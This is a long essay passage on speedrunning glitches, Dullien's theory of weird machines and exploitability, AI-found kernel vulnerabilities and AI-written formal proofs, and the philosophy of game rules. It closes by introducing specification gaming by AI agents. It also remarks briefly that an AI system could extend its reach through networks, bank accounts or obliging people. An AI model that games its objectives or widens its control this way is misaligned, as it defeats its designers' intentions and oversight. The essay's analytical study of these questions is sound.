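According to Cook and colleagues, speedrunners usually count a game as complete when the credits roll or the player loses control for the last time, so a jump to the credits qualifies. Some Hackaday readers disagreed, and one compared the jump to winning at chess by throwing the opponent's pieces off the board.

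A player who only wants to reach the credits may not need to run new code. TASVideos' *NEW CREDITS WARP WITHOUT ACE FOUND BY AMARATICANDO* describes a glitch that involves dropping Yoshi into a pit while his mouth is full. The glitch writes directly to the game mode byte, and changing that byte is enough to finish the game.

Code execution has saved much more time in *Ocarina of Time*. Reid (2026) says that a method discovered in January 2020 cut the record from about 18 minutes to 3 minutes 47 seconds. The game keeps updating an object after unloading it, even if other data has taken its place in memory, and players use those updates to write instructions.

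### A shopkeeper's timer as an address

In *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* (2002), players found a way to jump to the last mission without writing any new instructions. The game's missions are scripts, lists of instructions that the main program carries out. When a script calls a subroutine, the program saves the return address on a list called a stack. When the subroutine ends, the program takes the address off the stack and continues from there.

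Some scripts never call a subroutine, so their stacks are empty. Nick007J, in *Info*, investigated what happens when such a script runs a return instruction. The program counts the entries on a stack with a 16-bit number that cannot be negative, so subtracting 1 from 0 gives 65,535. The program then looks for the return address in entry 65,535, far beyond the end of the stack. Players call this a *script stack underflow*.

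What the program finds there depends on which of 128 slots the script occupies. For slot 67, it finds a timer belonging to a hardware store's shopkeeper. The program fills the slots from 127 downwards, so a new script goes into slot 67 when 60 others are already running. A new game starts with 51 scripts running. In Nick007J's version, the player reaches 60 by completing one mission ten times, which removes one script and adds ten.

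The timer counts the milliseconds since the shopkeeper disappeared, which happens after the player robs or kills him and leaves. The script that starts the final mission occupies bytes 53,475 to 53,716. The player therefore has to come back between 53.475 and 53.716 seconds after the shopkeeper disappears, a window of about a quarter of a second. Coming back stops the timer. The player then buys a property using a replay recorded earlier and immediately starts a police mission, and the program uses the timer as its return address.

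Even a player who hits the window usually crashes the game. Nick007J estimated that about 20% of timer values avoid a crash. *Not All Exploits Are Bad*, a blog post about the glitch, gives the chance of success as 26.67%. Lenngy, in *How to start Back Alley Brawl using SSU*, a guide for runners, expects a crash about three times in four, but admits not having tested this properly.

The glitch saves enough time to be worth the crashes. *Not All Exploits Are Bad* puts the record at 53 minutes without the glitch and 8 minutes 11 seconds with it, including the final mission, which the player still has to complete. Sportskeeda's *GTA Vice City speedrun guide* dates the faster run to October 2021. Obbe Vermeij, a former developer at Rockstar Games, which published *Vice City*, was surprised by an eight-minute run. According to GTA BOOM's *Speedrunner Completes GTA Vice City in 8 Minutes, Ex Developer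 Weighs In*, he explained that the game fails to clear some data properly when a player restarts or uses a replay.

Players wondered whether the next game, *San Andreas*, had a similar weakness, and a runner called Powdinet looked for one on and off for more than three years. Powdinet's 2019 post, copied in Decicus's *Grand Theft Auto*, explains the trick that finally worked. Starting a police mission at a particular moment makes the program enter a script three bytes late, in the middle of an instruction that copies the game's clock into a variable. The program then reads the bytes that should identify the variable as an instruction to call a subroutine, and the clock supplies the address. PC Gamer's *New GTA* reports that the record fell from nearly four hours to 26 minutes. The trick works only in the Windows Store version.

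In both games, the player chooses where to enter the developers' existing scripts. This gives the player much less power than running new code, but it is still enough to skip most of the game. For someone with a specific goal, calling existing routines out of order can be as useful as complete control.

### What total control leaves fixed

Players call it *total control* when they can make a console run any instructions they like. This is the closest that games come to a world without a rulebook, because the player is limited by what the machine can do and no longer by the game's program.

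*Submission #10588* (IgorOliveira66X, 2026), a tool-assisted run of 2 hours 42 minutes, changes the music, graphics, colours, text and cutscenes of *Super Mario World* during play. It also gives the second controller's buttons new functions, such as infinite jumps and access to any song in the game. IgorOliveira66X started the project without understanding some of the basic ideas and learned them along the way, partly from ChatGPT.

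The console's memory also limited the run. The run's main routine sits in an unused 504-byte area directly after a routine that the game runs every frame.

Entering code was another constraint, because the code and the ordinary controls both came through the controller ports. For about the first 87 minutes, the game had to freeze for a few frames whenever IgorOliveira66X entered code this way. After that, a different method let the third and fourth controllers carry code while the other two still controlled the game.

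The Pokémon team hit the same kinds of limits on a larger scale. They had wanted to show crude video on the Super Nintendo, but gave up because they couldn't send data fast enough and the processor was too slow. Text takes far less data, which is partly why they made a chat program instead.

The limit of 64 bytes per frame was tight even for text. Potter, who wrote the chat program, used only five bits for each common letter, so three letters fitted into two bytes. The spare bit could signal that the two bytes held two less common characters instead. The program could also show a picture of the TASVideos website, but the team first had to remove duplicate pieces of the image to fit it into the console's video memory.

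*Pokémon Red* went on playing its music after the team had taken over the Super Nintendo, so they sent an instruction to stop the Game Boy's clock. This stopped the music in the emulator, but on the real console it continued until the Game Boy side had corrupted itself badly enough to crash.

The performance relied most on outside equipment for its connection to Twitch. The Super Nintendo could not reach the internet, whatever program the team put into its memory, so a laptop collected the Twitch messages and sent them to the replay device, which passed them to the console as button presses. The laptop also produced the voice of a robot that talked with the game's hero. When the picture of the TASVideos site changed colour on the console, the team changed the real website to match.

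Complete control of a computer therefore only lets someone affect the things connected to it, and here people had chosen the connections. Attaching a laptop with internet access would let the same computer affect much more, as long as the laptop acts on what the computer sends. For an AI system, the equivalent connections might be a network, a bank account or people willing to follow its instructions.

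The team had also planned to let Twitch viewers move a camera in the room by typing directions into the chat. They had a computer-controlled camera but ran out of time to test it. During the show, viewers appeared to be steering the camera, but a volunteer was moving it by hand.

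## Formal theory: when a program permits more than its design

The *Pokémon Red* team took over a console much as attackers take over a server. Security researchers call the unintended computer that an attacker programs in this way a *weird machine*. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a conference talk. Researchers used it loosely for years before Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* defined it exactly in 2017. The paper compares two programs with the same design and shows that a powerful attacker can break one but gains almost nothing against the other.

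### The design as a machine

Dullien begins by describing the program that the developers meant to write as a *finite-state machine*. This is a set of states with one rule that gives the next state for each input and another that gives the output. Every program on a computer with finite memory fits this description, although the number of states may be enormous. The design is the *intended finite-state machine*. Developers rarely write it down in full, but nobody could say what counts as a flaw without some idea of it.

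The example in the paper is a small server that keeps secrets. Each message to it contains two numbers, a password and a secret, and each number has 32 binary digits. The server responds like this:

- If either number is zero, it prints 0.
- If the password matches one it already holds, it prints the secret stored with that password and deletes the pair.
- If the password is new and the server holds fewer than 5,000 pairs, it stores the pair.
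- If the password is new and the server is full, it prints 0.

Each possible set of stored pairs is one state of the design. Sending (7, 42) to an empty server moves it to the state where it holds that pair. Sending (7, 1) then makes it print 42 and become empty again. Any other nonzero number in place of the 1 would have the same effect.

Many malfunctions do an attacker no good, so the design also needs *security properties*, statements that should stay true whatever an attacker does. Here the property is that nobody can get a secret without knowing or guessing its password. Dullien makes this precise with a game. The attacker first sends the server as many messages as they like. The defender picks a password and a secret at random and stores them. The attacker then sends more messages. If the attacker sends n messages in total, the design should guarantee that

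P(the server prints the defender's secret) ≤ n / 2³².

Since 2³² is about 4.3 billion, an attacker who sends a million messages should have at most about one chance in 4,300.

### Sane, transitory and weird states

A real computer has memory cells with numbers in them, not a state called "holds the pair (7, 42)". Dullien's imaginary computer has 65,536 cells of 32 binary digits each, and a handful of instructions for adding, copying, jumping, reading and printing. The programmer must make this general-purpose computer behave like the intended machine, much as an emulator makes a laptop behave like a Nintendo 64.

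Let D be the set of design states and C the set of states the computer can be in. Two maps connect these sets.

The *instantiation map*, γ: D → P(C), takes a design state to the set of all computer states that can represent it. This set is a member of P(C), the collection of all subsets of C. The map gives a set because one design state usually has many representations. For example, if the program keeps its pairs in 5,000 numbered slots, the single pair (7, 42) could be in any of them.

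The *abstraction map*, α: C → D, goes the other way and takes a computer state to the design state it represents. It is only a partial map, because many computer states represent nothing in the design. Every state in C belongs to exactly one of three kinds:

| Kind of state | Definition | Example from the server |
|---|---|---|
| Sane | α gives it a design state | Memory holds one complete pair |
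| Transitory | The computer is partway through an intended step and will complete it, whatever input comes next and before it prints anything | The program has written a new password but not yet the secret |
| Weird | Any other state | Two stored pairs have the same password |

A party of 255 in *Pokémon Red* is a weird state, because the design allows at most six. Dullien says programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of such states, but a hardware fault or a damaged copy of the program can also cause them.

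This classification is only as clear as the design. Programmers often work from an incomplete specification, or without one, so somebody has to decide what D contains.

### How inputs become instructions

A program in a weird state usually keeps running. When the next input arrives, the program applies its usual instructions to whatever is in memory. Those instructions were correct for sane states, and they still produce a definite result in a weird one.

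Dullien argues that sending input to a program is always a kind of programming. A developer thinks of the code and the contents of memory as the program, and of the input as data. An attacker, who controls the input, can think of it as the program and of the contents of memory as its data. The two views are mathematically equivalent. Which one we take doesn't matter while inputs can only move the computer between sane states, because the designers intended all of those moves. It starts to matter when the computer is in a weird state, where the same inputs may lead to states that nobody planned.

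The weird machine consists of the weird states, one of which is the starting point, and the program's ordinary responses to input. It stops if the computer returns to a sane or transitory state. Each kind of input works as an instruction, as tossing an item did in *Pokémon Red*. Nobody designed this instruction set, and it is often very awkward to use. An attacker has to work out what each instruction does, and can't know in advance how many states can be reached or how powerful the machine will be.

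To exploit a program, an attacker gets it into a suitable sane state, moves it from there into a weird state, and then programs the weird machine. An *exploit* is a weird-machine program that violates a security property. By this definition, a glitch that leads to a weird state may still be useless to an attacker.

### Nine messages and one flipped digit

Dullien wrote two versions of the password server. The flat-array version has 5,000 slots of two cells each and searches them in order whenever a message arrives. The linked-list version stores each pair in a three-cell record containing the password, the secret and a *pointer*, which is the number of the cell where the next record begins. It searches by following the pointers and keeps a separate list of free records.

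Once during the game, after the defender has stored the secret, the paper's attacker may pause the program at any moment, flip one binary digit in memory, and let the program continue. The digit can be anywhere except the first seven cells, which hold the processor's working values. Few real attackers could do this so precisely, but a program that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones.

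The linked-list version does not withstand it. In Dullien's diagrams, the attacker stores three pairs and the defender then stores one, in the record that begins at cell 9. (The diagrams number the cells from the first one after the working values.) The attacker retrieves two of their own pairs and stores two new ones in the freed records. One of these now points to the other, which sits just before the defender's:

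| Cell | Contents | Role in the correct record | Role after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Password | None |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Secret | Password |
| 8 | Pointer | Pointer | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Password of the next record | Pointer |
| 10 | Defender's secret | Secret of the next record | None |

The pointer to the attacker's second record is 6, or 110 in binary. The attacker flips the last digit, which changes the pointer to 111, or 7. The program now reads a false record that begins one cell too late.

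The attacker sends the number in cell 7 as a password, which they know because they chose it as a secret. The program finds a match, prints the contents of cell 8, and frees the false record. To free a record, it writes the location of the next free one into the record's pointer. That location is 12, and the false record's pointer is cell 9, which holds the defender's password, so that password is now 12. The attacker sends 12 as a password and the program prints the defender's secret.

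The attack takes nine messages. The security property limits the chance of success with nine messages to about one in 477 million, but with the flip the attack works essentially every time.

Throughout the attack, the processor runs only the programmer's instructions, in an order the programmer intended. Many defences aim to stop attackers from sending the processor to the wrong instruction, so they would not have prevented this attack. Dullien suggests that attackers like to take over the processor mainly because its instructions are well documented and easy to use.

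### Why the flat array is safe

The same attacker gets almost nothing from the flat array. Dullien's proof lists what a single flipped digit can do to a stored pair, and shows how an attacker without the power to flip digits could get the same benefit by sending ordinary messages:

| Effect of the flip | State afterwards | Substitute without a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a password | Sane | Retrieve the pair and store it under the new password |
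| Changes a secret | Sane | Retrieve the pair and store it with the new secret |
| Turns a password into 0, which frees the slot | Sane | Retrieve the pair |
| Makes two passwords the same | Weird | Use a spare password that nobody else sends |
| Turns a secret into 0 | Weird | Send (0, 0), which also prints 0 |

The first two substitutes require the attacker to know the password. Without it, the flip doesn't help the attacker either. For example, flipping a digit of the defender's password replaces one unknown number with another.

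Two of the five effects produce weird states, so a weird machine exists, but it can hardly be programmed. If two pairs share a password, sending that password prints one of the secrets, deletes that pair and returns the server to a sane state. Any other message leaves the duplicate in place. A flat array has no pointers, so the attacker can't make the program mistake a password for a pointer and overwrite it.

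The substitutes can take extra messages. The program puts a new pair into the first empty slot, so an attacker who wants a particular slot may have to fill up to 4,999 others and empty them again afterwards. That makes 9,998 messages, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000. The flip is therefore worth at most 10,000 extra messages, and the attacker's chance of success is at most

(n + 10,000) / 2³².

For nine messages this is about one in 429,000, whereas the linked list gives up the secret every time.

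Dullien concludes that the flip gains the attacker less than "a single bit", meaning it doesn't double their chances. The argument only supports this for attacks of more than 10,000 messages. In a shorter attack, 10,000 extra guesses could more than double the chance of success, although that chance would remain tiny. Readers also have to check the proof's list of possible effects against the code themselves. The proof covers only one flip, so two flips would require a new analysis.

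### How much complexity is enough

The printed listings of the two servers are 45 and 66 lines long. Dullien takes the linked-list server as evidence that even programs much simpler than people commonly assume can be exploitable, and expects that someone with enough time to prepare could exploit most programs.

Experts have often wrongly judged flaws to be harmless. The paper mentions flaws in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache, and memory chips in which digits flip at random. In each case, much of the security community believed that attackers couldn't exploit the fault, until somebody exploited it. The mistake is easy to make because calling a flaw harmless means claiming that no harmful program exists in a language that nobody has used before and whose instructions people can learn only by experiment.

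The flat array is the counterexample. It has the same design and still has weird states, but they are of no real use to the attacker. It is slower because the program may have to look through all 5,000 slots for each message. So the second step of the inference about the physical world, that programs permit more than their designers intended, reflects how people usually write software. Programmers can write it differently, with some trade-offs, and in simple cases they can prove that they succeeded.

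### Hundreds of flaws in one program

AI systems have made it much easier to measure how much software resembles the linked list. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. It is supposed to stop someone with an ordinary account from taking full control of the machine. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published by the AI company OpenAI on 4 November 2026, reports that a single automated run searched for flaws that let users get around this restriction, confirmed 948 of them, and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million.

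Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) adds that the system reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities, of which 948 were distinct, and puts the average cost at $1,279 each. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the system had working exploits for all 948. A working exploit shows that someone can use a program's departure from its design to do what the design forbids, while a crash would show only that the departure had occurred.

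By 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic had used its Claude models to find and disclose 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). It knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Finding flaws has become easy enough that it is no longer the slow part of the work.

The flaws remained in these programs for many years while many experts read the code. These flaws are stronger evidence than game glitches that ordinary software permits far more than its designers intended, because kernel developers, unlike most game designers, try hard to keep attackers out.

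### Proofs for existing software

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a precise statement, its *specification*. A test tries some inputs, but a proof can cover all the inputs that the specification allows. These proofs used to take experts years, so few programs had them.

AI systems can now write the proofs. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that people don't have to trust the AI, because a small program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects invalid proofs. If a model writes nonsense, it has to try again.

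Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source code libraries. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that checks software for crashes by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude turned the existing tests, which check for crashes only on the inputs they try, into specifications stating that the code doesn't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes.

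The proofs come to about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives roughly 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed. One of them, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs write past the end of the memory set aside for them, much as the swapped Pokémon did.

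In Dullien's terms, these proofs show that no permitted input can take the program into certain kinds of weird state. They don't show what would happen if it entered one some other way. A proof of this kind could hold for a correctly written linked-list server, and one flipped digit could still expose the server's secrets. The flat-array proof instead assumes that the damage has happened and limits what an attacker can gain from it.

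### What a proof takes for granted

A checked proof still leaves some things for people to trust. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof for the code library behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Those lines rest on about 26,000 lines that the checker takes as given: the specifications and a mathematical description of what each processor instruction does. Readers can rely on the result without reading the proof, provided those 26,000 lines are right.

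The proof is about a model of the processor. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees for the 123 libraries hold within a modelled Linux system on a RISC-V processor. RISC-V is an open processor design, and most servers and desktop computers use a different design, x86. Compiling the same library for x86 produces different instructions, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof also doesn't rule out a fault in a real chip.

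Proofs about compiled code require less trust than proofs about source code, the text that programmers write. A proof about source code also has to assume that the compiler translates it correctly into instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about the finished x86 instructions of a complete program, which avoids that assumption. The Anthropic and DeepMind proofs also concern compiled code. But some assumptions always remain. According to the Ethereum Foundation, a set of proofs about SP1, a virtual machine that runs RISC-V programs, relies on the model of the instruction set, the tools that convert code and model into the checker's language, and the statements of the theorems themselves.

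Those statements are often the weakest point. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that proofs take little effort, the hard part is choosing what to prove. The guarantees for the 123 libraries cover 239 specific entry points and establish that the code finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A compression library could meet those guarantees and still return the wrong file every time. A version of *Super Mario 64* in which Mario still jumps backwards through locked doors could meet them too, because his speed corrupts no memory. To exclude the trick, somebody would have to write the intended rule about doors into the specification.

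Even Dullien's small server has a gap of this kind. In the game that defines its security, the defender stores a secret and never retrieves it. When an owner does retrieve a secret, the flat-array code sets the password to zero but leaves the secret in its cell. An attacker who then flips the last bit of that zero changes the password to 1 and can use it to retrieve the old secret. The theorem still holds for the game it describes, and one more instruction to erase the secret would close the gap.

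## Whether a game's code is a rulebook or a physics

In *Super Mario 64*, a player can jump Mario backwards through a locked door. Whether this breaks a rule depends on whether the game's code is a rulebook or something more like physics. If it is a rulebook, the jump is allowed because the code makes it possible. If it is more like physics, people still have to decide whether to allow the jump.

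Hemmingsen argues that a game's code is a physics. The "law" in the title *Code is Law* could mean a statute or a law of nature, and Hemmingsen means the second. Laws of nature determine what can happen but don't forbid anything, so on this view a player who gets through a wall has found a new use for the physics of the game's world.

On this view the rules come from the players. Hemmingsen calls speedrunning a *metagame*, a game that players invent and play inside somebody else's software. The programmers are like the builders of a swimming pool, who don't decide what counts as a valid race in it. As evidence, Hemmingsen notes that when developers release an update that removes a glitch, runners often require everyone to use the older version. If the programmers made the rules, those runners would no longer be playing the game.

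### Walls "coded to be impassable"

In a 2009 article, Seb Franklin wrote that speedrunners "pass through walls that are coded to be impassable" and reliably collect items that are "coded to be random". Franklin called speedrunning a kind of "nonexistence in relation to software". In 2014, Scully-Blaker objected to that description because runners study a game's code so closely, but accepted that the remark about walls might be true. Scully-Blaker rejected that remark too in *Re-curating the Accident* (2016), arguing that if players can pass through a wall, its programmers coded it as passable, even if by mistake.

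Franklin seems to use "coded to be" for what the programmers were trying to do, and Scully-Blaker for what they actually did. In World 1-2 of *Super Mario Bros.*, the programmers tried to make a solid wall but wrote a routine that pushes Mario through it. Scully-Blaker's usage is more helpful for predicting what the game will do. It also fits Franklin's example of random items, because games usually calculate "random" events from numbers in memory. Hemmingsen reports that players of *Final Fantasy VII* open and close a menu in certain places to avoid enemies that seem to appear by chance.

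Scully-Blaker calls what a program actually does its *explicit rules*, and what players assume about it its *implicit rules*. In *Ocarina of Time*, the implicit rule is that Link needs three stones, an ocarina and a song to get past the Door of Time. Under the explicit rules, he can also use a skip to get past it without them.

Explicit rules are the same thing as implemented mechanics, and Scully-Blaker says that nobody can break them. "Rule" is therefore an awkward word for them, since a rule is normally something a person could break. The problem with implicit rules is that players' assumptions can be wrong about the design too. Ricksand points out that one dungeon in *Ocarina of Time* is full of walls that look solid but that the player has to walk through to progress.

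### A new high jump or a shortcut

Hemmingsen's favourite comparison is between a player who finds a glitch and the high jumper Dick Fosbury, who went over the bar backwards when other jumpers did not. His technique, the Fosbury Flop, worked so well that it became standard. According to Hemmingsen, Fosbury used the laws of physics in an unexpected way, and the player does the same with the laws of the game.

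James Newman, who wrote about speedrunning in 2008, made less flattering comparisons. He likened rocket-jumping to performance-enhancing drugs, and sequence breaking to "finding a shortcut and missing out half of the race". Rocket-jumping is a trick in the shooting game *Quake* in which players use explosives to throw themselves to places they could not otherwise reach.

Hemmingsen thinks glitches look like cheating mainly because their effects are so large, since game code is much looser than real physics. But a marathon runner who cuts across a park obeys the laws of physics, as does a high jumper using the Fosbury Flop, so those laws can't explain why the Flop was fair and the shortcut isn't. The shortcut is unfair because marathon organisers set a course, whereas the rules of high jumping left room for a new way over the bar.

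In a note, Hemmingsen considers a version of this objection, that the Flop was consistent with what the makers of high jumping intended, whereas glitches presumably go against what the programmers intended. Hemmingsen replies that the makers of speedrunning are the runners, not the programmers. Newman's comparison therefore works if the designers lay down the course, but not if the runners do. In any%, the runners do, and they have chosen to leave most of the course open. In a glitchless category, they have agreed to put some of the designers' course back, so a jump through a wall really is a shortcut.

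### What runners ban

Runners have many rules of their own, mostly about what a player may do to the machine. Hemmingsen sorts their bans into four groups: altered hardware, altered code, deceptive recordings and cheat codes.

The hardware rules ban controllers that press a button rapidly by themselves or replay a stored sequence, and tools that display the game's memory during a run. They also ban *cartridge tilting*, in which a player lifts one side of the cartridge while *Ocarina of Time* is running to make Link glitch in a useful way. The most common deception is *splicing*, which means joining pieces of different attempts and presenting them as one attempt.

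Scully-Blaker reproduces a similar list from Speed Demos Archive, a website that hosts speedruns. The site generally bans emulators, except in official re-releases. An emulator can load a game faster than the original console, and its saved states make splicing easier. PC players may reassign keys but not automate key presses.

Many of these rules keep times comparable. Hemmingsen suggests that a swimmer who set a world record in a pool on the moon would have trouble getting it recognised. Still, runners accept quite a lot of variation in game versions and consoles. They play story-heavy games in Japanese or Chinese because the text takes up less space and scrolls past sooner. Scully-Blaker watched a runner play *Ocarina of Time* on the iQue, an obscure Chinese console that apparently runs the game without lag.

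The boundary between playing a game and tampering with it also looks partly conventional. In the any% category of *Pokémon Red*, runners reset the console while the game is saving, which corrupts the saved file and lets them jump to the ending. The in-game clock hardly runs during this, so the record is 0:00, and so many people share it that the main leaderboard site doesn't list them. Runners accept this reset but reject tilting the cartridge, though both interfere with a working machine in much the same way.

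Hemmingsen draws this boundary by extending the comparison with readers who skip around in a book. Tearing out pages or gluing in new ones would change the book itself. Likewise, runners may use the code however they like, as long as they don't change it.

This works for most glitches, but arbitrary code execution is harder to classify because it adds new instructions in memory while leaving the program on the cartridge unchanged. This is much like altering the program, except that the player does it just by playing. Scully-Blaker noticed the difficulty in a *Pokémon Yellow* run that rewrites the game's memory, and suggested that "a game's very code can be a set of implicit rules". In practice, runners seem to care most about how new instructions get into the game, and they accept those entered through the controller.

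### Why runners ban cheat codes

A *cheat code* is a secret input that the developers put into a game to give the player an advantage. In *Sonic the Hedgehog* (1991), one code lets the player choose which level to start on. In *Grand Theft Auto IV* (2008), the player can dial numbers on the hero's mobile phone to restore his health, armour and ammunition.

Runners ban these codes, even in categories that allow glitches. The codes work through the ordinary controls, leave the program unchanged, and are often the fastest way to finish, so the ban is hard to reconcile with the view that runners may do whatever the program permits.

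Hemmingsen rejects two easy explanations:

- Cheat codes might be outside the game, because the player enters them before the run starts. But the phone numbers in *Grand Theft Auto IV* work during play. Runners of *Ocarina of Time* may also save and reset in order to return Link to his house, so leaving the game for a moment can't be the problem.
- Cheat codes might remove too much of the skill. But some glitches remove just as much. One glitch in *Ocarina of Time* makes Link practically invincible, and others in *Sonic the Hedgehog* take him from near the start of a level to its end. Runners accept both.

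Hemmingsen's own explanation is that runners want to *subvert* the game, by playing against the designers' intentions or without regard to them. A glitch that skips a level subverts the game, but a level-select code doesn't, because the designers included it to let players skip levels. Hemmingsen therefore ranks subversion first among the values of speedrunning, followed by shared knowledge of the game and then skill.

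This answer fits the two games above, but it fits *Super Mario Bros.* less well. The room of pipes behind the wall in World 1-2 is a *Warp Zone*, a shortcut the designers built to let players skip whole worlds. Scully-Blaker describes a 2011 record run of 4 minutes 58 seconds that uses Warp Zones. The designers intended Warp Zones to greatly reduce what a player has to do, so by Hemmingsen's test runners ought to ban them. Someone could reply that a player has to reach a Warp Zone by playing. That seems right, but then the objection to cheat codes is about how the player gets the advantage and no longer about subversion.

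Designers can also plan for sequence breaks. *Nintendo's real problem with Donkey Kong Bananza speedrunners* (2026) reports that the game's makers included some skips intentionally. Players who finish a racing section without the animal ride hear special dialogue about it. Hemmingsen says in a note that an intended glitch is arguably more of a cheat than a glitch. But if a runner had been using such a skip for a month when a director mentioned in an interview that the team had expected it, it would be strange to start calling a good run a cheat because of the interview.

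The appeal to subversion is also in tension with the rest of Hemmingsen's argument, in which the programmers' intentions don't bind runners at all. If glitches differ from cheat codes because they subvert those intentions, runners still need to know what the intentions are.

Scully-Blaker's simpler answer is that cheat codes do belong to a game's explicit rules, and runners exclude them under separate rules of their own. This doesn't explain why runners chose to ban them, and a taste for subversion may well be part of the reason. But the answer doesn't require one principle to explain every ban, and it is consistent with runners using Warp Zones.

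### Whether speedrunning is a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued that playing a game requires accepting inefficient means. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, and the easiest way to get it there would be to walk over and drop it in. Golf exists because players agree to use a club instead. Suits called this acceptance the *lusory attitude*, from the Latin for play.

Speedrunners look for the most efficient route, so it is fair to ask what inefficiency they accept. Jason Holt, another philosopher, raises a related problem for video games in general. Chess players refrain from breaking rules they could break, but nobody can break a video game's code. The code therefore can't supply the kind of rule that makes something a game.

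Hemmingsen agrees with Holt about the code and finds the missing rules in the controller. Runners could reach an ending most efficiently by altering the program to load it immediately, but they accept the much slower method of pressing buttons until it appears. Football needs rules about what players may do because they act in the same place where the goals count. In a video game, players act in one world to get results in another, and Hemmingsen says the interface between the two limits them as rules limit footballers.

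This reply needs a small correction. A controller is hardware, and nobody can break its limits any more than they can break the code. But a runner can break the agreement to use only the controller, and that agreement plays the same role as the golf club.

Someone who recognised no limit except what the machine allows would not be playing a game in Suits's sense, and would have no reason to leave the memory editor closed. The same is true of any agent that wants only the result, because the lusory attitude makes sense only for someone who also cares about playing.

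### What counts as a glitchless run

Runners who want to restore the intended rules have to say what those rules are. The *Ocarina of Time* community votes on techniques and has two versions of its glitchless category, one of which allows techniques that the other bans. Ricksand looked for a principle that could replace the votes.

Most people would want a glitchless run to exclude walking through solid walls and using cheat codes. The difficult cases are exploits of mechanics that work as designed. One is the *damage boost*, in which Link jumps from a ledge with a bomb and the explosion carries him further. Ricksand's discussion gives these verdicts:

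| Approach | Walking through a solid wall | Damage boost | Cheat code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalism: the code is the rules | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Conventionalism: the players' shared agreements count | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed |
| Interpretivism: follow the best reading of each mechanic's purpose | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Strategic fouls: allow a player to accept a penalty for an advantage | Ban | Allow | Ban |
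| Ricksand's test: respect what is true in the fictional world | Ban | Allow | Ban |

Formalism provides no way to distinguish glitches from anything else in a game. Conventionalism describes what runners do but gives them no reason to vote either way, and under it the same run could be a record one year and invalid the next. Interpretivism bans too much. Casual players are supposed to avoid explosions, so the best reading of an explosion is as a punishment, and runners could not use one to their advantage.

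The comparison with strategic fouls comes from basketball, where players may foul deliberately because the penalty hurts their team less than letting play continue. Similarly, Link can run across lava, losing some health to save time. The comparison gives sensible results for the cases in the table, but many exploits carry no penalty. For example, Link can reach some high ledges just by jumping from the right spot. Ricksand argues that defending exploits by the skill they require doesn't work either, because that standard would also exclude easy moves that the designers intended. For example, *Devil May Cry* has an item that kills every enemy on the screen and takes no skill to use.

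Ricksand's own test is whether a technique contradicts what is true in the game's fictional world. Explosions push people in Link's world, so the damage boost passes. No law of nature there makes him visit the dungeons in order, so he may visit them out of order if he can do it without glitches.

Ricksand admits that the test is imperfect. It does not apply to abstract games, which have no fictional world. It is also unclear whether Link should be able to gain height by swinging his sword in mid-air, or whether fans could explain every glitch as magic. Runners make Link walk backwards because he moves faster that way, and it is hard to say whether this is a fact about his world or the program.

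The *Pokémon Red* community had to settle a case like this in 2016. A runner called Gunnermaniac beat the glitchless record by less than a minute, finishing in 1 hour 48 minutes, in a run that used a bug called Instant Text. If the player ends a conversation with one particular character by pressing B, later text appears much faster until the game next asks a yes-or-no question. Runners had known about the bug and tolerated it until somebody set a record with it. According to Scully-Blaker, the community then invited everyone with a time of 2 hours 10 minutes or better to discuss the bug and vote. This led to a separate category for minor glitches, at least for the time being. The glitchless category had already allowed another oddity, which speeds up parts of a battle when the player's Pokémon is nearly beaten.

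### Reading intentions from a finished program

A finished program contains evidence of what its designers wanted. The routine that pushes Mario out of blocks makes little sense unless somebody wanted blocks to be solid. But the evidence can mislead. *Ocarina of Time* contains a working spaceship from another Nintendo game. Scully-Blaker reports the common belief that the programmers used it to test flying enemies and never removed it. Somebody put it there deliberately, but probably not for players to fight.

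Ricksand prefers to ask what a *hypothetical designer* would have intended, judging by the game as players find it. If the actual designers' intentions counted, a runner would have to find out whether each glitch was left in deliberately. Asking about a hypothetical designer is easier, but it replaces a fact about real people with an interpretation that players can dispute.

Someone with the complete code of *Ocarina of Time* could work out that Link can get past the closed Door of Time and that he can walk through the false walls in the dungeon. The collision checks alone wouldn't show that the designers intended only the second. A pedestal in front of the door has an inscription about three stones, an ocarina and a song. The inscription is also in the program, as a string of bytes, but it helps only a reader who understands it as an instruction from the designers.

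## Experiments: AI agents that exploit the implementation

A player who sends Mario through the wall in World 1-2 normally knows that the designers meant it to be solid. An AI agent that learns by trial and error often has no information about what the designers intended. It gets a score for each attempt, and its training favours whatever raises the score. *Specification gaming* is meeting the letter of an objective in a way that the designers did not want. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) applies the term to any action that scores highly and the developers or users did not intend.

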